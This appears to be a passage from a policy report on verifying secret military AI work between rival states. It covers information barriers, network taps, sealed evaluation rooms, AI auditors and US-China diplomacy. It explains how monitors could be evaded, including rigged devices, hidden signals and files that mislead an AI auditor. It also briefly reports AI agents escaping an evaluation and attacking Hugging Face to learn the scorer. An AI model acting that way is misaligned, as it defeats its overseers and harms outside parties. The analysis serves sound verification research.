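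American law protects intelligence employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but it does not let them take classified information to a foreign inspector. An AI agreement could authorise the host's inspection staff to tell the foreign inspectors that a report was false, without revealing anything else about the program. The foreign inspectors would need to meet every member of the staff alone, regularly and for the same length of time, so that a meeting would not identify an informant. They should treat a tip as a reason for another check, not as proof, because a rival could bribe someone to make a false accusation.

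The right to speak to inspectors in private is of little use to people who are afraid to do so. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists asked for a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because a private conversation could have made them look like traitors.

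Employees of private companies can also have reason to be afraid. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, an inspection agreement should state in advance exactly what staff may tell outsiders, since neither side can protect staff for a conversation if the two sides disagree about whether it was allowed.

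Personal liability would give the inspectors another reason to be honest. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make violations a crime, and an AI agreement could add a penalty for signing a false inspection report. But the prosecutor would usually work for the government that had ordered the lie. Even in the United States, where the courts are independent, a president could pardon the inspector. Other countries could impose travel bans or freeze the inspector's foreign bank accounts without help from the host's courts, although this would not deter someone who never went abroad.

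Whistleblowing and liability would therefore give China more assurance about the United States than they would give the United States about China. An American engineer who knew of a secret violation could hope for a sympathetic newspaper, a good lawyer and perhaps a hearing in Congress. A Chinese engineer would face courts that answer to the Communist Party, a press that the party controls, and espionage laws that allow the death penalty. American negotiators would be unwise to accept a promise from Beijing to protect whistleblowers in place of evidence they could check themselves.

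## Automated inspection that limits what people see

A government could check evidence about a rival's secret program without any person seeing the secrets. A machine would examine the material and display only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Arms control specialists call this an information barrier and have been trying to build one for nuclear warheads since at least the 1990s. A secret data centre poses much the same problem, because the host has to prove something about an object it cannot let anyone study.

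### Red and green lights for plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Some of this material still had secret properties, such as the shape of a warhead part. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001), written by the head of the agency's office for the project, explains that the three parties considered every possible kind of measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

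They decided instead to build a machine that would compare its measurements with unclassified reference values. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer about a closed container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed mass?

The machine would use a gamma-ray detector for the first two questions and a neutron counter for the third. Inspectors would see a green light for each yes and a red light for each no, and the machine would shut down if anyone opened it. Weapons plutonium generally contains at least 93% of the isotope plutonium-239. If the threshold were 93%, parts with 94% and 96% would both produce a green light, and the inspectors would not learn the exact composition of either.

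The American and Russian governments declared the study complete in 2002, before the system was ready, and the IAEA never used it. Scientists from the two countries kept working on a prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated one that satisfied Russian security officials. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have had to satisfy itself that the system gave true results.

### The double trust problem

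Both sides have to trust an inspection device. The host needs certification, a check that the device does not store or transmit secrets, while the inspecting state needs authentication, a check that nobody has rigged it to show a green light.

These two checks interfere with each other. A host that takes a device apart to look for a hidden transmitter also has a chance to alter it, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls "a prime opportunity for tampering". Under New START, inspectors who wanted to bring their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched, and stored the equipment in its own building between visits. This was tolerable for simple tools, but a machine that measures warheads directly would need much stricter authentication.

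The Trilateral Initiative never fully solved this problem. Shea expected each host to manufacture the instruments on its own territory and certify that they were safe from espionage, and he called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task. Having the IAEA supply the equipment would not have helped much. According to Mayhew, the two governments would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. The three parties eventually agreed to design, build and test everything together. They also planned to use reference samples of plutonium, some of which should pass and some fail, so that the IAEA could check that the red light came on when it should. These tests would catch crude rigging, but perhaps not a device built to give false results only when it received a hidden signal.

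Britain and Norway tried designing equipment together from 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered information barrier made from ordinary commercial parts. The barrier checks only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to what the processor runs, to learn which version was easier to authenticate.

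After eight years, the British and Norwegian governments still described their device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The two countries are allies, and the device checks only one thing. The United States and China would be unwise to expect quicker results in trying to agree on a machine that examines AI code.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Some physicists have tried to design inspections that never record the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a physical version that tests whether an object matches a reference item the inspector already accepts as genuine.

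The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they have no electronics to rig. The host, working alone, first exposes the detectors to neutrons in a pattern that is the negative of the reference item's image. The inspector then chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which item. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds its image to the negative, and both sides count the bubbles.

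If the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles at each spot, the host loads 700 at a spot where the reference item lets through enough neutrons to make 500. At a denser spot, where only 300 would form, it loads 900. A genuine item brings both spots to about 1,200, with random variation of about 35. The inspector would see the same result with no item in the beam, and so learns only that the item matched. A fake that let through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles at the first spot would bring the total there to 1,400, far too many to be chance. The uneven pattern might also reveal something about the host's secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

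A cheating host could prepare negatives that match the fakes, but it doesn't know which detectors the inspector will put behind the genuine reference item. If there are *n* items and all but the reference are fake, the chance that the host escapes detection in one round is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that an item passes when it is tested against the wrong negative. With ten items and β at 10%, this comes to 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to less than 4%.

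Philippe and colleagues tested their system on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes rather than warheads. They compared a reference pattern with one identical pattern and four altered ones, and could confirm a match and reject items that differed significantly. Two papers from other groups, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) and *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019), used physical effects that also distinguish isotopes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an analog information barrier that distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium hoax. The barrier's designers favoured analog circuits partly because nobody can yet inspect a modern digital chip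 completely.

These are laboratory results. Fear of leaks has kept every method of authenticating warheads out of practical use for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018).

The comparison methods also need a genuine reference item. Under the 2017 experiment's solution, inspectors would arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen missile base and take a warhead from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. An AI inspector could similarly insist on a copy of the model from a randomly chosen computer in military use. But the physicists' preference for simple devices can't be applied to AI inspections, because only a complex digital computer can examine an AI model.

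### An automated check, step by step

Imagine that the host says a group of 400 chips on its base only answers analysts' questions, using an approved model, and never trains anything. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, traces how a rival could check such a claim:

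1. All data passing between the chips and the outside world goes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment and sends it to both governments. The host keeps the traffic itself.
2. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the commitments at random.
3. The host feeds the matching traffic, the model and some technical records into a sealed group of computers on the base. These confirm that the traffic matches the commitments.
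4. The computers repeat the original calculation to see whether it produces the same output.
5. They run the agreed tests, for example to find out whether the work was training and whether the model was on the approved list.
6. If the computers agree, the result goes to both governments. When nothing is wrong, this may be no more than a list of the commitments they checked.
7. The host erases the data from the computers.

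A rival could uncover a simple secret in a commitment by guessing. If the commitment contained only a chip count between 1 and 100,000, the rival could compute the code for every possible number and see which one matched. The host prevents this by mixing in a long random number, which it reveals only if it later opens the commitment.

Repeating the work exposes a lie because, to hide a forbidden job, a host would have to invent an innocent one that produced exactly the same traffic. Repeating only a sample of the work takes much less computing. If each sample takes one chip an hour to repeat, 24 chips could repeat 300 samples in about half a day, while the hypothetical base with 20,000 chips performs 480,000 chip-hours of work daily.

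Results are hard to reproduce exactly because AI chips round them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two computers that are working properly might then produce different results, or a dishonest host could hide information in the differences. Cankaya addresses this by recording the details that affect rounding, such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the chips handled together. He has shown that a computer can reproduce the results of a model with four billion parameters (learned numbers) this way, but the largest models are hundreds of times bigger.

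For the last step, Cankaya describes a way to confirm that AI hardware has erased its data. The inspectors fill the memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that had secretly kept a file would not have room for all the random data. The test takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. It may also miss spare capacity on the drives. A military would probably rather shred the drives, which it could do because the computers never leave its base.

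The procedure works best when models are answering questions. The chips in a large training run exchange so much data that either the monitored boundary has to enclose the whole run or the taps have to sample much faster cables. Isolating a group of 400 chips would still be useful, for the same reason as Scher and Thiergart's suggested small groups with slow outside connections. Inspectors would also have to look for other ways to carry data across the boundary, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya expects shielding, filters and jamming to reduce such leaks to a very low rate but not to stop them completely.

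### Where the secrets would go

The main designs differ in where the secret data goes and whose hardware examines it. In the design by Harack and colleagues, encrypted data goes from the base to the jointly guarded neutral data centre, where human assessors could also work.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program that ran. The other uses separate devices attached to the network. They suggest that states could use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

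Some leading AI chips already include confidential computing, but both governments would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. China would be relying on an American company such as Nvidia, or the United States on Huawei. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer could not replace that trust with inspection. New security features would take several years to reach enough chips, while separate network devices might be ready after several months of concentrated work. These devices can also use older and simpler chips, which the two countries could manufacture together.

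Cankaya's design needs no chip that both sides trust, and the data stays on the host's base. The sealed room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data. Before any result leaves the room, glass fibres split the signal so that each party can compare it with the result from its own computers. The host can then check that the inspecting state's computers have released nothing extra, and the inspecting state can rely on the result from its own computers. If the results differ, nothing leaves the room and the two governments investigate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the 2026 proposal for recording a data centre's traffic, applies the same principle inside the network tap.

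Both sides need to inspect only the simple optical parts, such as the fibre splitters and one-way links. Each government's trusted computer can also be quite basic, because it can pass the heavy calculations to ordinary, untrusted AI chips. It must withhold the host's claimed answer from those chips so that a rigged one cannot fake a match.

This scheme would require a military to load its secret model onto a computer that its rival built. An American security officer would never approve a Chinese machine for classified data under the normal rules, so the treaty would need an explicit exception. The machine would have no outside connection, but Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A computer could be rigged to signal one bit by disagreeing with the others. The governments would therefore have to limit how many failures they tolerate before investigating.

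Of these designs, a military would probably prefer Cankaya's because it could guard the sealed room itself. A neutral data centre would be easier to defend in one respect, because there would be only one or a few of them. Every monitored base might need its own sealed room, and each additional room is another place where something can go wrong.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the rival's computer unnecessary. The host would compute a proof that it had done the declared work, and the inspecting state would check the proof at home. These proofs are slow to produce. In one system that Cankaya cites, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of about 2,000 word fragments through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation it would normally finish in about a second or less. At that rate, 300 proofs would take one chip 67 hours, which is bearable for a small sample.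 But most of these systems reveal the model's basic structure, and none yet reproduces the exact rounding of AI chips inside a proof. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they improve.

Baker and colleagues are more concerned with how to combine methods. They propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use
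- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think that taps, sensors and chip features, once fully developed, could each verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover one another's mistakes. If each missed 30% of violations independently, all three would miss the same violation less than 3% of the time. But their failures would not always be independent. An undeclared data centre would have none of this equipment, so all three would miss it, and only people, including spies, could find it. Baker and colleagues consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

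### Fixed tests, people and AI auditors

A computer can confirm that a model is on an approved list without exercising judgement. Other rules are much vaguer. If an agreement prohibited using AI for covert propaganda, for example, a person or an automated system would have to distinguish a health ministry's campaign from an intelligence agency's, even though the same approved model might have written both.

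| | Fixed tests | Human auditors | AI auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions | Precise ones, such as whether a job was training | Purpose, intent and unclear documents | Similar to those for people, on a much larger scale |
| What remains afterwards | Nothing, if the host erases the computer | Whatever they remember | Nothing, if the host erases the computer |
| Main weakness | The host can design around a known test | Bribery, threats and divided loyalty | Deception by the material, or hidden behaviour |
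| What both sides must trust | Code they can read in advance | The people | A model that nobody can fully examine |
| Readiness | Good for simple questions | Available now | Early demonstrations |

Fixed tests are the easiest to agree on. The inspecting state can also improve them later and apply the new versions to old records, since the host has already committed to those records. A cheating host would therefore have to guess what tests its rival might invent in the next few years.

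If the inspecting state keeps a test secret so the host can't prepare for it, the host needs some assurance that the test isn't collecting military information. Harack and colleagues call for research on meta-evaluations, which would show that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that meta-evaluations may never be perfect.

Human auditors can ask questions that nobody thought of in advance, but they also remember what they see, so the plans for human assessors at a neutral site involve isolation and work bans. An AI auditor could read the same files and then lose everything it had learned when the host wiped the computer. Each new check would start from the same saved copy.

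Cankaya describes two early projects that suggest how this might work. Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude read measurements such as power use and temperature, decide whether a machine was training a model or answering questions, and list the evidence for its verdict. In *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits of information. That project relies on confidential computing, so it still requires trust in the chip.

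Governments could test an AI auditor on thousands of planted violations before using it, which they cannot do with a person. The Trilateral Initiative planned a similar test using plutonium samples that should fail. But a host could hide instructions in its files to mislead the auditor, and tests with planted violations might not reveal every trick.

Choosing the AI auditor is also difficult. If each government uses its own model, the two models will sometimes reach different judgements even when neither has been manipulated, and a system that releases only matching results will then release nothing. If both use the same model, the results can match, but neither government can rule out that the other has trained some hidden behaviour into it. Governments should also confine an AI auditor at least as strictly as the model it examines. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken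 out of a cyber evaluation in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

For now, it would be safer to base verdicts on fixed tests and use AI auditors to pick out records for closer review. A mistake by the auditor would then waste inspectors' time or cause them to miss a lead, but would not by itself produce an accusation.

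### A data centre in a shipping container

All these designs require the rival to know where the chips are, which a military may refuse to reveal. Harack and colleagues suggest research into containerised data centres that inspectors could verify and the host could then move to an undisclosed location. Nobody has published a tested design.

In a plausible version, inspectors from both countries would meet at an agreed site, count the chips in a container, install the monitoring equipment and seal the doors. The host would then take the container away and connect it to power. The rival would know how much computing power the container held but not where the container was.

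If each container held 500 chips, the imaginary base would need 40 containers. One container alone would take about 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a single container would hardly matter to an agreement that limited large training runs. The inspectors would mainly need to make sure the containers were not working together. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train models across distant sites, so the inspectors would have to monitor the containers' traffic even when the containers were far apart.

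Monitoring could reveal where the container is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 200 kilometres. To hide the location, the host could send its commitments through a relay and release them once a day, but the inspecting state would then know less about when the work took place. The container could also be found by other means, because one with 500 chips needs about 750 kilowatts of power and satellites can follow the truck that moves it.

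Guarding the container is harder still. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring because he doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, but a rival can't post guards at a secret location. The host could instead bring back a few randomly chosen containers each month for inspection. These recalls would interrupt the host's work, and a commander might refuse to give up a container in a crisis.

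Containers might suit a military's ordinary data processing, but they would not help with computers built into weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of serious effort, states will have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons.

### What exists and what is missing

Much of the needed technology exists in some form, but nobody has publicly assembled it into a system that could withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their six layers have not yet been built or stress-tested.

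| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information barriers for warheads | Prototypes tested on plutonium, and laboratory experiments | Use in a real treaty |
| Cryptographic commitments | Standard software | A rule for what to record and how to divide it |
| Confidential computing | Features in some leading AI chips | A chip that both rivals trust |
| Network taps | Commercial equipment | A version hardened against both governments |
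| Exact repetition of AI work | A demonstration on a small model | Faster methods for the largest models |
| Sealed evaluation room | Similar devices for warhead data | A working version for AI |
| AI auditors | Early demonstrations | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| Containerised data centres under inspection | A research proposal | A design and a test |

The network tap's basic job is routine. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But the exchange was not defending them against its own government and a foreign one at the same time, as an inspection would require. Cankaya also wants a companion device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Researchers have built one with a programmable switch, but he would prefer fixed circuits because they are harder to tamper with. Nobody has made that version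 yet.

He wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It is too early to tell whether that is realistic, since he has not settled how to install the equipment securely or even how to power it.

### Installation, repairs and disputes

People would still have to install the system. Someone from the inspecting state must confirm that every cable leaving the monitored chips passes through a tap, because the system would miss any data sent over an untapped cable. A British-Norwegian exercise in 2010 showed how secrecy can hinder this kind of work. Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site to plan how they would use seals and a radiation detector with an information barrier. For security reasons, their hosts would not give them building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether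 the seals and detector would work or whether the host could falsify the measurement.

Inspectors at a data centre would likewise need to know a good deal about the cabling and power supply before they could trust an automatic verdict. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend settling such details well before a visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise from 2010 and 2011 in which the participants' confidence in the process proved easy to disrupt.

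Repairs would regularly bring people back. If 5% of the chips failed each year, technicians at the imaginary base would replace about 1,000, or nearly three a day. Every repair would be a chance to bypass a tap or plant a device. Cankaya proposes monitoring everyone who enters and everything they touch, and suggests that the host require inspection teams to include people with varied backgrounds who watch one another. The host's technicians could do the work while the rival's inspectors watched from where they couldn't see the screens. The host could also keep the broken parts for later examination.

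The hardest job for people would be settling disputed results. A failed check might mean cheating by the host, a chip malfunction or a software error. If one check in 10,000 failed for innocent reasons, a system performing 300 checks a day would raise a false alarm about once a month. Treating each alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if governments routinely dismissed alarms as faults, a host that cheated could blame a fault too.

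Cankaya wants the two governments to agree in advance on a series of steps that ends with a finding of error or cheating, but he doesn't specify the steps. The governments might first repeat the check on different hardware, then open the records on either side of the disputed one, and finally show the material to confined human assessors. Each step would reveal more to the inspecting state. The host should therefore accept the whole series before the system is switched on, because once accused, it will suspect that every request for more access is an attempt to spy.

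## Whether rival states would accept inspection of secret military AI

Two rival governments could refuse even a workable inspection of their secret military AI, because each would have to weigh what it learned about the other against what it revealed. Political scientists have studied why this bargain usually fails for weapons, and much of their explanation also applies to secret AI work.

### Two thresholds

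Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why they rarely do. The inspecting state needs enough transparency to be confident that the host is complying, but the host needs transparency to stay low enough that its rival can't use what it sees in a later crisis or war. If the inspecting state needs more transparency than the host can safely allow, no level of inspection satisfies both, and the two sides keep arming even though each would have preferred a limit it could check.

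Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that those three contests account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

Suppose each visit to a suspicious site has a 30% chance of finding a violation if there is one, and an 8% chance of exposing a serious military weakness. The inspecting state wants at least a 90% chance of finding an existing violation within a year, and the host will accept at most a 25% chance of exposing a weakness in that time. If the visits are independent, *n* of them find the violation with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ and expose a weakness with probability 1 − 0.92ⁿ.

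Under the assumptions in the first row of this table, the inspecting state needs at least seven visits, because six give it only an 88% chance. The host can tolerate at most three, because a fourth would raise its risk to 28%, so no number of visits is acceptable to both. The other rows change these assumptions.

| Case | One visit finds a violation | One visit exposes a weakness | Visits needed | Visits tolerable |
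|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Better detection | 60% | 8% | 3 | 3 |
| Better protection of secrets | 30% | 4% | 7 | 7 |
| Better analysis of everything inspectors see | 45% | 15% | 4 | 1 |

A deal becomes possible if inspections detect violations more reliably or protect secrets better. It also becomes possible if the inspecting state accepts less certainty. Three visits already give a 66% chance of finding the violation, and some governments would settle for that.

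The theory leaves out governments that simply want to win. A state that refuses inspectors may be protecting its secrets, or it may have no interest in a limit, and outsiders often can't tell which. In the August 2026 War on the Rocks article that described an agreement on declaring large training runs, Daley considered the possibility that a big enough lead in AI would give one country a lasting and decisive advantage. The leading country would then have no reason to warn its rival of anything, however safe the inspections were.

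### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how two properties of a technology affect arms control: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the two uses share facilities and industries. They argue that agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and share facilities.

If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to see more to be sure which it is, so the inspecting state demands more transparency. If weapons work shares a building with other valuable work, inspectors will see the other work too, so the host tolerates less transparency.

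Daley illustrates this by comparing missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. These difficulties are one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, though negotiators also disagreed about export controls and biodefence research. The United States rejected the draft inspection rules in 2001.

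AI computing falls between these cases. A big data centre is about as easy to find as a missile silo, but inspectors inside it would face the same problem as with the fermenter, because one cluster can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency in a single day.

Negotiators can avoid part of the difficulty by writing a treaty that covers every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would then need to establish only that something is a training run and how big it is, not whether it is military. A treaty that limited only military AI would require them to judge the purpose of each run, and would give each government an incentive to call its projects civilian.

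Shared facilities are largely a policy choice, and the U.S. Army's leasing program is making them more common.

### Whether better analysis makes inspection riskier

New satellites, sensors and automated analysis should help, since they let governments verify more with less intrusion. Daley accepts this but argues that the same tools also let governments extract more unintended information from whatever the host hands over, even if that is only a long series of verdicts without supporting detail.

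In the last row of the table, better analysis raises the chance of finding a violation from 30% to 45% and the chance of exposing a weakness from 8% to 15%. The inspecting state needs four visits instead of seven, but the host can tolerate only one, so the two states still cannot reach a deal.

Daley expects the problems to make one another worse. A host that fears better analysis will release less, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will use that doubt to demand more access. Better algorithms add to the pressure because they may let a run below the limit produce a model that once needed a run above it. If they halved the computation required every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to catch the same models. The imaginary base with 20,000 chips could reach the new limit in about 18 days instead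 of 145, leaving inspectors much less time to notice.

As a remedy, he proposes a design rule called filterability. The host should be able to check for itself what the inspecting state collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that monitoring of AI chips could meet this standard against a hostile government.

Privacy-preserving design is a partial answer. The plans by Harack and colleagues predate Daley's article, but they would let only an agreed result leave the guarded site, and better analysis cannot recover information that the result does not contain.

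The arithmetic supports them, as long as the results follow a fixed timetable. Suppose an automated system sends one verdict about a base every midnight, whether or not anything ran that day, and an honest base fails by accident once in 10,000 days. Because the verdict would almost never change, it would carry only about half a bit of information a year. A daily figure for chip use, on a scale with 100 levels, could carry about 2,400 bits a year and would show every busy period. The host would also have to send the same number of cryptographic commitments each day, adding dummies on quiet days, so that the rival couldn't identify busy days by counting them.

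This reply works well for routine operation, but it is much weaker during installation visits and disputes over failed checks, when people have to see more. It also does not address satellites, hiring records and other sources of information that need no agreement, though a rival would exploit those anyway.

### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban in early 1963 shows how governments decide how much inspection to accept. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded such visits as an opening for spies.

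In 1960 the United States asked for 20 inspections a year. It later came down to seven, and Khrushchev offered three. Seismology had improved since 1960, but that doesn't explain why three inspections were too few when seven were enough. President Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and some senators thought seven was too few.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually measured each other's underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for years because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. A new protocol in 1990 gave each country the right to take such measurements of larger tests, and the treaty took effect that December.

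The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspection of secret nuclear test sites, 27 years after they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. By then the rule had changed from a complete ban on tests to a limit on their size, scientists from both countries had tried out their instruments together, and relations between the two governments were far better. An AI agreement could deliberately copy the first two changes, but the improvement in relations was mostly luck.

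### What the three governments have signed

On paper, the United States, China and Russia have all accepted intrusive inspection. All three belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets other members request a challenge inspection almost anywhere, including on a military base. In 1996, all three signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion. Both treaties let the host protect unrelated secrets through managed access.

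Later US conduct is less encouraging. In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections at any time and almost any place. By 1991 it was arguing for limits, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had considered what inspectors might see at their own sites. In 1998 Congress authorised the President to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

The test ban treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. During the negotiations, China tried to make inspections harder to approve. Under the compromise, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council.

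China has stayed out of nuclear arms control with the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, while each of the others is believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. Chinese officials have also long said that secrecy protects a small arsenal, because an enemy that knew exactly where the weapons were might be tempted to destroy them first.

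Chinese officials could make the same argument about AI chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. The Commerce Department had tightened US export controls days earlier. If inspectors counted the chips on Chinese bases, the United States would learn whether Bessent was right and how well those controls were working. China would probably want something valuable in return, and looser controls are the obvious thing to ask for.

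Russia had the longest experience of foreign inspectors and has recently moved furthest from inspection, most clearly by suspending New START. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it, and Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

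The US position is unclear. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would develop an AI system that everyone could trust to verify the ban on biological weapons. A year later, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) He may see no contradiction between using AI to inspect other things and keeping inspectors away from AI.

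### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that they would set up a protocol, in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Keeping models from non-state actors is an easier subject than military AI because the two governments share that goal.

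In late September Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published separate texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that match in substance but use different names for the technology. The next exchange would take place in November according to the Chinese text and by November according to the American one.

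Neither commitment involves inspection. A War on the Rocks article (2026), written between the summit and the planned November meeting, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement and so are not arms control. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the same year they failed to agree on inspections. The hotline was still useful in October 2016, when Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

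The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is mostly undefined. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Officials would also have to answer when the other side called, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

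According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods could help prepare for inspection, since the two sides would later need to agree on what a test proves. But each country could take part without testing any of the other's models.

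Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, says the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that this account mentions no limits on military systems. It is clear only that the two presidents discussed the subject and that the American side considers it settled.

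The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. It is unclear whether they met. Even a successful meeting would probably not have covered inspection, since the preparations were about the dialogue's agenda and the earlier announcements dealt with warnings and testing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. That seems right for now. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have gone somewhat further, proposing that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that the two governments should agree on what human control means. Neither government has endorsed these proposals,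 according to The Straits Times, and they don't include inspections either.

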